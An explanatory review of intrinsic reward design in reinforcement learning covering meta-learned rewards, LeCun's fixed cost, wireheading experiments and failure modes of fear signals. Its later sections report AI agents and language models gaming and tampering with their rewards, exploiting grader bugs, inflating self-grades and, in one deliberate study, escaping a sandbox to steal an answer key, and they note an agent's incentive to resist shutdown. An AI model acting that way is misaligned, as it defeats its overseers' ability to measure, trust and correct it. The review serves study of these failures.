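Evolution makes random changes and keeps the ones that work. A gradient method instead calculates which small change to the reward would raise the designer's score. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) introduced one that adjusts the reward during the agent's lifetime, but it works only for agents that plan by searching ahead. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) extended the idea to agents that learn a policy.

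Their agent has two sets of adjustable numbers, θ for the policy and η for the intrinsic reward. It repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts for a while with its current policy.
2. The program changes θ to increase the extrinsic reward plus λ times the intrinsic reward. Call the result θ′.
3. The program works out how a small change in η would have changed θ′, and how that would have changed the extrinsic return.
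4. The program changes η in the direction that increases the extrinsic return alone.

Steps 2 and 4 have different aims. The policy learns from both rewards, while the program judges the intrinsic reward only by how much extrinsic reward it helps the agent earn. The third step is an application of the chain rule from calculus:

∂J/∂η = ∂J/∂θ′ × ∂θ′/∂η

where J is the expected extrinsic return. Strictly, the program needs new experience from the updated policy to estimate J. To save time, it reuses the old experience and gives each action more or less weight according to how much likelier the new policy is to choose it.

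Suppose the robot starts out choosing each route half the time, with a learned heat penalty of 3, a λ of 1 and a policy learning rate of 0.1. If the extrinsic reward includes repairs, the short route yields 7 on average and the long one 8. Raising the penalty would make the updated policy choose the long route slightly more often, which would increase the average extrinsic reward. ∂J/∂η is therefore about +0.006, and the program raises the penalty. If the extrinsic reward leaves out repairs, the short route yields 10 and the long one still yields 8. ∂J/∂η is then about −0.012, and the program lowers the penalty. The penalty would gradually shrink, as a cost weight does when a program tunes it on the task reward alone.

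A learned Lagrange multiplier doesn't fade in this way while the robot is over budget, because it responds to a measured cost. It is also a single number, whereas η can be all the weights of a neural network that assigns a reward to every combination of situation and action.

Zheng, Oh and Singh tested the method on 15 Atari games and some simulated robots. On most tasks, their agents did better than agents that learned only from extrinsic reward. In the Atari tests, the researchers tried up to 24 combinations of two settings for the new method and reported the best results, while the agent without a learned reward used standard settings. Some of the improvement may come from that extra tuning.

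### A reward for a whole lifetime

The 2018 method adjusts the reward for one agent on one task. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), Zheng, Oh and colleagues instead trained one reward function over many agents' lifetimes, each of which could include hundreds of episodes.

In the inner loop, a new agent starts a new task with a random policy and learns only from the intrinsic reward. A recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, computes that reward from the agent's entire history so far, including the extrinsic rewards. In the outer loop, the program adjusts this network so that agents trained on its output earn more extrinsic reward over their lifetimes. When a lifetime ends, the program discards the agent and keeps the reward network.

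One lifetime can involve thousands of policy updates, too many for the program to trace the effect of a reward through all of them. So it traces the effect through a limited number of updates, and a second network estimates how much extrinsic reward the agent will earn in the rest of its life.

The clearest example of a learned aversion comes from a small grid world with three objects. At the start of each lifetime, the program draws each object's value from the range in the table and keeps it fixed until the lifetime ends.

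| Object | Range of values | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 to 0 | −0.25 |
| C | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 |

Object B is never worth more than C, so the agent has no reason to try it. The reward network learned to give the agent negative rewards, throughout its life, for heading towards B. These penalties came from the experience of earlier agents, and no programmer wrote them. A new agent still starts with a random policy, so it is likely to run into B a few times before the penalties steer it away.

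Object A is a harder case because it is worth less than C on average but sometimes much more. If the agent takes one object per episode, always choosing C earns 0.25 per episode on average, while trying both and then keeping the better one earns about 0.40 once both have been tried. Trying A instead of C lowers reward by 0.25 on average in that episode and then adds about 0.15 per episode, so the gain exceeds the loss after two more episodes. The learned reward encouraged agents to try A and C in the first two episodes and then return to whichever was better.

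A reward network trained to improve each episode separately wouldn't learn this, because an episode spent on a bad A would count only as a failure. When Zheng and colleagues trained the network on episode returns, it did worse in this world and in two of the other three. Access to the agent's history also mattered, because without it the network has no information about which objects the agent has tried.

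In another world, the agent had to find a hidden goal that stayed in one place for all 200 episodes of its life. The learned reward led agents to visit new places until they found the goal, then go straight back to it. Standard novelty and curiosity bonuses led agents to keep looking elsewhere even after they had found it.

The learned reward could also prepare agents for a change. In a version of the object world, A and C swapped values every 250 episodes, with one worth 1 and the other −1. A few episodes before each swap, the network began to give agents negative rewards for taking the object that was still better. This made their behaviour more random, and they adapted faster once the values changed. The internal cost helped only because the swaps were regular and it came just before them.

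The aversion to B has the same limitation, because if B became the best object in a later lifetime, the penalties would keep most agents from finding out.

A learned reward can transfer better than a learned policy. When Zheng and colleagues swapped left with right and up with down in the agents' controls, new agents could still learn from the reward, because it depended on where they went and not on which action they took. Two methods that transferred policies did badly. The reward also worked for agents with extra diagonal moves and for agents that used Q-learning, although it had been learned from a different kind of agent. But on the original task, one of the policy methods did better than the learned reward, because its agents started out able to move around.

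### Moving beyond grid worlds

Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, applied the same approach to a simulated robot arm, without calculating how each reward changes the policy. They treat the reward network as an agent whose action at each step is the reward it gives. They train this network with PPO to increase the return of the policy that learns from it. The method takes less computation and works with any kind of learner, but its training signal can be noisier because it doesn't use information about how rewards affect the policy.

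Each new policy had only 4,000 steps, or eight episodes, to learn a task such as pressing a button or closing a door. Policies trained on the learned reward succeeded more often than policies trained on detailed, human-designed rewards. The reward network received only a sparse signal of success or failure during these tests, but it had already learned from the detailed rewards on 50 training versions of the same task, so people still had to design those rewards. The clearest results are for new positions of a familiar object, not for new kinds of task, and they come from only three separately trained reward networks per method.

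None of these experiments tested whether a learned reward prevents serious damage. The worst outcome in the object world is a reward of −1, and the penalty for a failed episode with the robot arm is 0.2.

### LeCun's fixed cost

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposes that designers write the basic costs by hand and that the agent never change them. This position paper includes no experiments on the full design.

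LeCun's agent has a world model, which predicts what would happen after a series of actions, and an actor, which looks for the series with the lowest predicted cost. The cost, which he calls energy, is the sum of two parts. A fixed intrinsic cost measures the agent's current discomfort, such as pain or hunger. A trainable critic predicts future intrinsic costs. To train it, the agent takes past states from memory, looks up the costs that followed, and adjusts the critic to predict them.

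If the delivery robot worked this way, its intrinsic cost would rise when its motors got hot, and learning could not change that. The critic would learn that the corridor comes before the heat, so the predicted cost would rise at the corridor's entrance. LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to pain and the critic's prediction to fear.

According to LeCun, the intrinsic cost must be fixed to prevent "a kind of behavioral collapse or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He also doesn't want outsiders to be able to change it. Behavior could collapse, for example, if the cost module learned by reducing the cost, as the other parts of the agent do, because it could then output zero for everything.

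The learned rewards of Zheng and colleagues avoid this because the outer loop evaluates them with a separate, fixed score. Both approaches have a fixed measure of success and a trainable part that guides the agent towards it. But LeCun's critic only predicts the fixed cost, whereas a learned reward can take any value that helps the agent succeed by the fixed measure. It can reward a visit to A that will probably turn out badly, or penalise a choice that still works.

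LeCun's cost is also not entirely fixed. Another module, the configurator, prepares the agent for each task and may adjust the intrinsic cost "to drive different behavior at different times". If it could set the weight on heat to zero, the formula for heat would stay the same but have no effect.

### Byrnes's objection

In a 2023 response, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes argues that keeping the cost fixed doesn't help unless the designer knows what to put in it. Alignment here means getting an AI system to want what its designers intended.

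Part of Byrnes's objection is about pain, hunger and curiosity, which LeCun lists as possible drives. An agent that minimises hunger has a reason to secure its power supply and to stop people from switching it off, even though no one gave it those goals. Byrnes argues that removing these drives wouldn't solve the problem, because almost any goal gives a capable agent similar reasons, and curiosity may be necessary for the agent to learn at all.

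LeCun also suggests drives that would make the agent considerate, such as a lower cost when it perceives joy in people nearby. Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to write such a drive. He imagines people labeling video frames for signs of joy or praise, and engineers training a network on the labels, freezing it and putting it in the cost module. An agent might then strap people to beds and keep them on heroin, because they would praise it for continuing. Byrnes uses this example, which he doesn't offer as a prediction, to show that the frozen network would be applied to situations unlike any in its training data, and the critic to plans unlike any the agent had tried. A planner that searches for the lowest cost is likely to find cases where the network or the critic is wrong.

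LeCun could reply that this is an early proposal and that engineers make machines safe by refining them step by step, as they did with jet engines. Byrnes answers that a powerful agent's motives are too important to leave until later. He is probably right that LeCun's few sentences on considerate behaviour don't amount to a design. But Byrnes had to guess how the module would work, and his objection is much weaker for a robot with a narrow job and a cost based on motor temperature.

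### Can a fixed cost read a changing mind?

A reader pointed out that LeCun's cost module receives the perception module's or world model's representation of the state of the world, not raw video as Byrnes had said. Byrnes replied that this may make the problem worse. Those modules keep learning, so their internal representations change, and he didn't see how a fixed module could go on interpreting them correctly.

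Suppose the perception module describes each scene with 100 numbers, the seventh number happens to track heat, and the intrinsic cost is four times that number. After more training, the seventh number might track brightness instead. The formula would be the same, but the robot would now avoid well-lit rooms instead of hot ones.

Byrnes also thought that people would find it harder to label internal representations than video. If the agent notices that someone feels physically well but is distressed, the right label depends on which of the two the agent is attending to, and people can't read that from the numbers in its internal representation.

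The reader answered that "fixed" is a matter of degree. Engineers could change the cost very slowly, between versions of the system, and slow down changes to the world model as well, so that the critic, the engineers' tools and people's understanding could keep up. This would reduce the drift but give up some of the continual learning that the world model is meant to provide.

For heat, the designer can avoid the problem by connecting a thermometer directly to the cost module, since its readings don't depend on the robot's perception. The designer could also use a separate, frozen copy of the perception module as input to the cost module, although the copy wouldn't recognise anything new. Neither solution works well for something like human joy, which no sensor measures directly and which an agent may need to understand better over time.

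### Choosing what to fix

| Who sets the signal | What stays fixed | Who can correct it | What happens when conditions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer, with a trained critic | The cost formula | The designer, between versions | The critic relearns what leads to harm, but a missing cost stays missing |
| Evolution | The rules for birth and death | Nobody during a lifetime, only selection over generations | The signal adapts if enough agents survive |
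| Learning across lifetimes | The designer's score, and the reward network once training ends | The designer, by changing the score and retraining | The signal copes with the kinds of change it met in training |

If someone moves the furnace to the other corridor, a robot with a fixed heat cost still has the right formula, but its critic predicts the wrong costs until the robot gets hot in the new place. A reward network trained in many buildings with furnaces in different places might adapt after one hot trip, while one trained in a single building might go on penalising the old corridor. If the new danger is a chemical leak, which neither the cost formula nor the designer's score includes, nothing trains either robot to avoid it.

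A handwritten cost is also easier to correct. An engineer can read the formula, see that chemicals are missing and add them. With a learned or evolved signal, the engineer has to infer what the network penalises from its outputs, then change the score or the environment and train it again. This makes a handwritten cost the better choice for harms that are well understood and easy to measure.

Learning is more useful for deciding where to explore and when to stop, because the right choices depend on the agent's own limits and are hard to write down. The robot's designer could combine a fixed cost for measured heat with a learned reward for exploring the building. The score that trains the learned reward would have to include the heat cost, or the program could learn an exploration reward large enough to send the robot past the furnace.

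## How can an agent game its own internal signal?

If the designer hard-wires the formula for motor heat, as LeCun proposes, the delivery robot can't rewrite it, but it may still be able to cool the thermometer. The robot may also earn the same reward over and over while the formula and the thermometer both work correctly. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates these cases by what the agent changes.

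### Farming and tampering

Suppose the robot is rewarded whenever its motors cool down, but the designer forgot to penalize it when they heat up. The robot can then farm reward by repeatedly warming itself at the furnace and stepping back to cool off. A homeostatic reward closes this particular loophole by penalizing the heating.

The robot tampers with its reward function if it finds the file that stores its cost weight and changes the 1 to a 0. It tampers with the function's inputs if it packs ice around the thermometer, so that the formula still works but receives the wrong temperature. Both are called wireheading. Everitt and colleagues give a real example of reward function tampering from 1954, when researchers put electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains. The rats pressed a button to stimulate themselves and forgot to eat and sleep. Everitt and colleagues also give a hypothetical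 example of input tampering, in which a self-driving car finds a bug that makes its GPS report that it has arrived, and stops driving.

Whether an agent is tampering with its signal or influencing it legitimately depends on what the designer intended. A robot normally changes what its camera sees by turning its head, but taping a picture over the lens is tampering. Likewise, a robot may lower its temperature reading by resting in the shade, but not by blowing a fan at the sensor alone.

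According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper if it can and if doing so would increase the reward it observes. They describe designs that remove this goal. To prevent tampering with the reward function, the agent can judge every plan by its current reward function. A robot whose current reward function penalizes heat would predict that setting the weight on heat to 0 leads to hot motors, so it would reject the plan. One version of this agent also has a reason to block the designer's corrections, so they describe another version that ignores future changes to its reward function when it plans.

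The designer can prevent tampering with inputs by basing the cost on how hot the agent believes its motors are, instead of on the latest thermometer reading. A robot that has just packed ice around its thermometer should still believe that the motors are hot. Computing the cost then requires interpreting the agent's beliefs correctly, which is the difficulty Byrnes raised about LeCun's cost module. Both remedies also require an agent that plans with a model of the world, which ordinary Q-learning and PPO agents don't have.

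### A television and a drug

The best-known case of an agent gaming an intrinsic reward is the noisy television. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put an agent in a maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the room furthest from the start. The agent never found that room without a curiosity bonus, but it typically learned to reach it every time when given a bonus for reaching situations it predicted badly. Adding a television, and an action that switched it to a random channel, drastically slowed learning, although some agents still learned the task after a long time.

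This is farming, because the agent changes the channel rather than its reward. The bonus never runs out, because even a perfect model can't predict a random channel. In a much smaller version, Lidayan and colleagues found that a Q-learning agent reliably settled on watching television once the curiosity bonus was large enough. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still describes the problem as open and proposes rewarding the agent for improvements in its predictions, which random noise can't provide.

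Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to produce something like addiction in the game Snake, where the player steers a snake that grows as it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. They added a "drug" that gave k times the reward of a normal seed but made the snake u cells longer instead of one, making the rest of the game harder. Agents trained with the drug scored worse than agents for which it had no effect. The drug-trained agents ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference wasn't significant, and Behzadan and colleagues acknowledge that these agents may simply have learned a mediocre policy.

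The theory doesn't support the experiment either. Their condition for guaranteed addiction is

(k − 1) / γ > n² − L₀

where n is the width of the board and L₀ is the snake's starting length. On their 8 × 8 board, with a starting length of 4 and γ = 0.9, k has to be above 55. They write that their third experiment meets the condition, but it used k = 6. They also require u to be larger than k, so a drug that met both conditions would add more than 55 cells to a snake with only 60 free cells to grow into.

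*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports a clearer effect in a 3D world. As the researchers turned up a setting that represents addiction, the share of time agents spent at the drug rose from zero to between 63% and 78%, while they moved roughly the same amount as before. Because the researchers induced the addiction, this doesn't show that agents develop it on their own.

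### A button that relieves every need

The television's bonus has no limit, so a natural precaution is to limit the reward an internal signal can give. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether a limit is enough. The agent has three needs: to explore, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number from 0 to 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows a little every step. A new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1, and picking up an object or opening a door lowers the matching need by 1, to a minimum of 0. The intrinsic reward is homeostatic, and the drive is the sum of the squared needs.

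The agent also earns a task reward of almost 1 for finishing quickly. In DoorKey, it has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. It sees only the seven-by-seven area in front of it.

One of the seven actions normally does nothing. In half of the comparison, Metoyer turned it into a button that resets all three needs to 0. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, this is input tampering, because the button changes the needs that the reward function reads. (The needs are only counters, so the button is tampering only in the sense that Metoyer meant exploring and opening doors to relieve them.)

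Metoyer trained PPO agents for two million steps and counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time near the end of training. Some runs used advantage normalisation. PPO rates each action by how much better it turned out than expected, and normalisation rescales these ratings so that every small batch has the same average and spread.

| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved with button | Solved without button |
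|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In total, agents with the button solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

### Why giving up was not the best policy

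The starting drive is 3 × 0.5², or 0.75. Homeostatic rewards form a telescoping sum, so the total reward from relief in an episode can't exceed that, however often the agent presses the button. An agent that never finishes the task therefore gets a total reward of at most 0.75.

An agent that presses once and then finishes the task gets much more reward. In DoorKey, the shortest solution typically takes 17 steps. The press gives 0.75 immediately, and the task reward after 17 more steps is about 0.97, or 0.82 after discounting at γ = 0.99. The needs grow back a little on the way, but the total is still above 1.5.

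Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each task by finding the shortest solution and replaying it with the full reward. At the growth rates in the table, the best solution that included pressing the button earned at least 1.46 on every layout. Pressing the button also adds almost nothing to the return of an agent that solves the task. In a simplified grid, it raised the best possible return by 0.012 at the slower growth rate and 0.048 at the faster one.

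Metoyer did this analysis after the experiments. The timing hardly matters for the cap, which is proved, but the layout check had to be revised. When needs grew by 1/20 per step in DoorKey, the shortest solution did not beat the cap on 35 of the 200 layouts. Metoyer then allowed the agent to drop the key and pick it up again once on the way, and the best solution beat the cap on every layout. No agent trained with the button at that growth rate, so the revision doesn't affect the main result.

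The solver used in the check also sees the whole map, while the agents had only a limited view. This difference matters less than it seems, because at the slower growth rate, agents without the button learned to solve DoorKey in about 20 steps with the same limited view. A policy that did this would also beat the cap with the button present.

### Gaming or failure to learn?

The agents with the button kept their needs low. When Metoyer replayed the trained DoorKey agents, they collected 93% to 96% of the possible relief, but their total return was less than half that of the best solutions.

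However, they had hardly settled on any policy. Entropy measures how random an agent's choices are, and for seven actions it can't exceed 1.946. The typical agent with the button had an entropy between 1.84 and 1.94 in each DoorKey setting. These agents picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%. An agent that chose at random would press the button on 14% of its steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6% or 10% of steps at the slower growth rate, and on 27% or 19% at the faster rate.

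An agent that exploits the button may still press it rarely, because it gains almost nothing from a second press soon after the first. With normalisation on, the agents pressed about once every 16 steps when needs grew slowly and once every 4 when needs grew fast. In both cases, a need that starts at 0 would reach about 0.1 between presses. The agents had apparently learned something about when to press, even though they hadn't learned the task.

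Most of the agents that failed also hadn't learned the task beforehand. Of the 80 DoorKey agents, 79 reached the goal at least once, typically early in training. Of these, 77 later failed, and only 7 of those had partly learned the task before they got worse.

Metoyer suggests that a nearly random agent presses often enough to collect most of the relief, so it mainly uses the signal to learn when to press. The frequent relief then outweighs the rare reward for reaching the goal. Metoyer hasn't tested this explanation.

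Part of the answer may simply be that pressing the button shrinks the rewards that would otherwise guide the agent through the task. Picking up the key when the need to pick things up is 0.5 gives a reward of 0.25, but if a recent press has left that need at 0.1, the reward is only 0.01. Even random presses would therefore remove most of the reward for picking it up. This could explain the DoorKey runs without normalisation, where agents with no intrinsic reward also solved 0 of 20.

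It can't explain everything. With normalisation on, agents that had only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs and KeyCorridor in 20 of 20, so a signal with a button was worse than no signal. It would help to test agents whose needs the program reset at random times. If they also failed, the problem would be the easy relief rather than the agent's control over it. Metoyer also used only one setting for PPO's bonus for random behaviour, which could matter a lot for agents that stayed this random.

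The result can fairly be called wireheading if the word means only that the agent relieves its needs with the button and leaves the task undone, but there is only weak evidence for wireheading in the stronger sense that the agent learned to pursue the button. Metoyer's summary similarly says that PPO fails to learn the task and that its press rate adjusts to how fast the needs grow.

### Putting a price on the button

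Metoyer then subtracted a cost from the task reward for every press, using DoorKey with the slower growth rate and normalisation on.

| Cost per press | Solved | Steps spent pressing | Typical episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 |

In the simplified grid, the best policy stops pressing once the cost exceeds about 0.011, so the change came near or above that point. Metoyer tested no costs between 0.01 and 0.1. After a press, if nothing else relieves the needs, they take about 29 steps to grow enough for the relief from another press to offset a cost of 0.1. An agent that solves the task is nearly finished by then. The agents still learned more slowly at a cost of 0.1 than with no button.

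This penalty works only if the designer knows about the button and detects every press. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) found in experiments on language models that penalties prevented the kinds of cheating a monitor detected, but the models still learned the kinds it missed. The paper proposes using the monitor's warnings to control what the model learns from each example, without changing the reward. A penalty also won't stop an agent that can edit the reward function, since the agent could delete the penalty.

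The effect of a press in Metoyer's experiment wears off because the needs grow back. But if the delivery robot can disable its heat sensor permanently, a small penalty won't stop it. At a cost weight of 1, the robot gains 2 on every trip by going back to the short route. With a discount factor of 0.99 per trip, the discounted total of those gains is 200, so the penalty for disabling the sensor has to exceed 200.

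### Farming without the button

Metoyer's agents could also farm by dropping the key and picking it up again. This became common in DoorKey, with normalisation on and no button, as the needs grew faster.

| Growth of needs per step | Runs that ended in farming |
|---|---|
| 1/640 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/160 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/60 | 4 of 20 |
| 1/40 | 9 of 20 |
| 1/30 | 18 of 20 |
| 1/20 | 9 of 10 |

At the fastest rate, the agents that farmed kept their need to pick things up low, but their other two needs rose almost to the maximum, and they lost between 1.27 and 1.54 in intrinsic reward per episode. So farming, like the trouble with the button, was a failure of learning and not the best policy under the reward.

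When normalisation was off, no agent with this signal farmed it in DoorKey. But Metoyer also tested an uncapped, fixed bonus for each event, and all 20 agents farmed that bonus without normalisation, picking up objects about 297 times per episode. Turning normalisation off isn't a general solution either, because agents with only the task reward then never learned DoorKey.

In KeyCorridor, agents repeatedly picked up the key early in training, but almost all of them had stopped by the end, and every run solved the task. A designer who tested in only one of the two environments would have misjudged how common farming is, overestimating it from DoorKey or missing it in KeyCorridor.

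### The predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of the four main rounds of experiments and grouped them into 23 hypotheses, of which 9 failed. Several of the failed hypotheses were about why agents farm. A formula for the temptation to farm predicted that a lower discount factor would cut the number of farmers from 7 in 10 to at most 2, but it stayed at 7. Metoyer also suspected that agents got stuck farming before they had ever found the goal. If so, starting them in the goal room early in training should have reduced farming, but 10 of 20 still farmed, compared with 9 without the head start.

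Two of Metoyer's other predictions, both about normalisation, also failed. Metoyer expected agents without normalisation to farm more as the bonus grew, but none did at any bonus size. Metoyer also expected normalisation to make more agents press the button repeatedly, but every agent with the button did so, with or without normalisation. A control that rewarded each event only once failed because the scoring rule mislabelled agents that had only prolonged their episodes.

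Agents didn't learn faster with needs that grow back than with needs that don't, which suggests that the signal helped by rewarding agents for the key and the door. The other three failed predictions were that farming would spread to KeyCorridor, that agents would keep pressing the button despite a penalty of 0.1, and that many of the agents with the button would learn the task and then lose it.

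The failures make the report more credible, but they also show that Metoyer can't yet predict when farming will appear. The evidence for the button's main effect is much stronger, because the effect is large and appeared in both tasks. From the second round on, a digital fingerprint lets readers check that Metoyer hasn't altered the prediction files, but no outside service recorded when Metoyer wrote them. Metoyer also found that the program missed door events during the first episode of each parallel copy of the environment. It is unclear how much this affected training.

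### Is a cost easier to game than a bonus?

Metoyer's signal rewards relief, so it doesn't show how an agent would game a plain penalty. No experiment covered here gives the same agent a cost and a matching bonus that are equally easy to tamper with.

An agent can gain only a limited amount by tampering with a cost. Once the robot has silenced its heat signal, the cost is 0 and can't go lower, whereas a robot that tampers with a bonus might raise it as far as the program allows. The gain also depends on how easily the agent could avoid the harm without tampering. Silencing the signal saves the robot 2 per trip rather than 4, because it could have avoided the heat by taking the long route.

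A designer who raises the cost weight to make the robot safer also increases what the robot gains by silencing its sensor. If the long route is also slightly hot, at 0.1, silencing the sensor gains the robot 2.1 per trip at a weight of 1. Above a weight of 80, the robot would otherwise stay in its dock, so silencing the sensor gains it the full 10.

An agent can probably silence a cost more easily than it can fake a bonus. A robot with a heat sensor might cover, unplug or break it, while faking a bonus requires a particular false reading. The designer is also less likely to notice a silenced sensor, because a robot that feels no pain looks like one that is avoiding danger. Treating a missing reading as dangerous heat would help with an unplugged sensor, but not with one packed in ice.

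The agent may have a reason to leave the sensor alone if it needs the readings for something else. Everitt and colleagues point out that this protection disappears when the agent and the reward function use different observations. Connecting a thermometer only to the cost module avoids the problem of changing internal representations, but it also means the robot can cover the thermometer without losing any information it uses.

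An agent can also game a cost, but not a bonus, by ending the episode. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. Their model gives death a value of 0, so the agent avoids certain death if all its rewards are positive and seeks it if they are all negative. Shifting the rewards from the range [0, 1] to [−1, 0] is enough to reverse its behaviour. Burda and colleagues note the same tendency in ordinary agents, which try to end an episode quickly when their rewards are negative. The agent of Sanchez and colleagues that walked into the road escaped its fear signal in this way, without altering the signal itself.

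An agent has less to gain from tampering with a cost signal than with a reward signal, but the cost signal needs more protection because many ordinary faults and ways of ending an episode lower it just as real relief would.

### Tampering by trained language models

The small agents in Metoyer's grid never clearly learned to exploit their button, but large language models have learned to exploit flaws in how people score them. In 2024, Anthropic reported that models trained on mild forms of cheating, such as flattery, sometimes went on to edit their own reward function without being trained to.

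METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code instead of solving the problem. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies, so their cheating did not come from misunderstanding the task. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 8 of 1,087 runs on one set of tasks but in 39 of 128 on another, perhaps because it could read the whole scoring function in the second set.

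*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026) describes a model that researchers deliberately trained on many tasks whose scoring could be exploited. The model became willing to tamper with its own reward function, and in simulated security tests it broke out of its restricted environment to steal an answer key. The researchers consider this a plausible picture of a real training run without serious efforts to prevent cheating, but not of their normal training.

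Cheating can also be hard to detect from behaviour alone. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) calls a model a "reward-seeker" if it aims for a favourable judgement from its grader instead of the behaviour its designers intended. Such a model behaves well wherever the grader is accurate. The paper cites several advanced models that began, partway through training, to reason explicitly about what the grader would reward.

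In most of these cases, the score comes from outside the model. The closest case to an internal signal is in Africa and Ting (2025), *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, where a model grades its own answer from 0 to 1 and receives the grade as its reward. The model can get the maximum reward by always giving itself 1, even for nonsense, and gets less if it grades an imperfect answer accurately. The models' grades became inflated. With Metoyer's button, the best policy would press it once or twice on the way to the goal. Here, tampering is itself the best policy, so an agent that learned better would tamper more reliably.

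## How can errors and outsiders corrupt the signal?

An internal cost signal can fail even when the agent isn't trying to game it. A false alarm can keep the agent away from the evidence that would correct the error. An outsider can also tamper with the rewards, labels or observations the signal depends on.

### A false alarm that protects itself

Suppose the delivery robot relies on a fear model, and its short route is actually safe. A trolley once hit the robot there by chance, so the fear model now predicts a danger of 0.9. With a fear factor of 5, the penalty is 4.5, which reduces the short route's reward from 10 to 5.5. The robot therefore takes the long route, which has a reward of 8. It would switch back if the predicted danger fell below 0.4, but that would require safe trips along the short route, which the robot no longer makes.

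The opposite mistake, an overestimate, tends to correct itself. If the robot estimates the short route's reward at 12, it takes that route, receives 10 and lowers its estimate.

Intrinsic fear trains on equal numbers of danger and safe examples so that old disasters keep influencing the classifier, but this can make a false alarm stronger. Suppose the corridor takes 15 steps to cross, the accident happened on the last step, and the fear radius is 5. The robot adds five corridor states to its danger list and ten to its safe list. The danger list now holds 100 states and the safe list holds 1,800, and neither ever drops an entry. The corridor makes up 5% of the danger examples and about 0.56% of the safe ones, so an accurate classifier that treats the corridor as one place would output a danger probability of 5/5.56, or about 0.9.

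| When | Corridor states on the danger list | Corridor states on the safe list | Predicted danger | Safe crossings needed to get below 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the accident | 5 of 100 | 10 of 1,800 | 0.90 | 10 |
| After 16,200 safe steps elsewhere | 5 of 100 | 10 of 18,000 | 0.99 | 97 |

The prediction rises from one row to the next even though nothing has happened in the corridor, because every safe step elsewhere shrinks the corridor's share of the safe list. The longer the robot stays away, the more safe crossings it needs to bring the prediction back down. This follows from the sampling rule, but no experiment covered here has measured it.

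### Extinction and deliberate tests

In psychology, extinction is the weakening of a learned fear through repeated harmless exposure. An extinguished fear often comes back, which suggests that the animal has learned something new without erasing the old memory. Maass built extinction and recovery into the trained agents' pain memory.

Extinction differs from forgetting because it requires evidence that the corridor is safe, which an agent that avoids the corridor has to go back and collect. If the robot's fear fades with time alone, the robot will return whether or not the corridor is safe, much as Maass's simulated workers kept returning to heavy work when they forgot how much it hurt.

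Random exploration produces few safe crossings. If the robot picks a route at random on 5% of its trips, it takes the short one on 2.5%, so ten safe crossings would take about 400 trips. If it instead makes that choice at every step and can turn back at any point, it will almost never get through a 15-step corridor by chance.

A deliberate test is faster. If the danger really is 0.9, the first crossing will probably reveal it, and the robot loses 2.5 on average compared with the long route. If the alarm is false, the robot gains 2 on every later trip. The test is a good bet if an accident means a loss of 5, but a terrible one if it would destroy the robot. In that case, the designer could send a cheaper machine first, or have the robot enter slowly and stop after a few steps.

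The fear model also has to give the test enough weight. Under the sampling rule above, one safe crossing barely changes the prediction, so an engineer who has confirmed that the accident was a fluke should delete its five entries from the danger list. Testing can't correct some signals. The chronic pain that Petrowski and Gašić simulated stayed constant whatever the agent experienced, and a low fear threshold like the one Sanchez and colleagues compared to anxiety would keep producing new false alarms.

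### Harm that never registers

An agent that has never experienced a harm has no reason to avoid it, so Maass's simulated workers readily moved to untried jobs. Maass compares workers with no pain signal to patients with Charcot arthropathy, who have lost sensation in a joint and keep loading it after an injury.

Maass tested the obvious remedy, assuming that untried work hurts, by giving workers a fixed, pessimistic estimate for every job they hadn't done. They worked until age 61.6 on average, two years longer than workers who started out optimistic and remembered their pain, but produced slightly less over their careers. Maass considers the comparison unfair, as with the workers who spared the knee from the first day.

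Pessimism worked here partly because the workers always had some job they believed they could do. A robot that assumes every unfamiliar corridor is dangerous may have no option it considers safe, and each time it is wrong, it raises a false alarm. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' safety critic, which is designed to overestimate the danger of untried actions, carries the same risk.

An agent that lacks a fear it needs learns it when the harm occurs, provided that the agent survives and a sensor registers the harm. But excessive fear can last indefinitely without any visible accident, so a designer who only counts accidents will never notice it.

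### Poisoned rewards and labels

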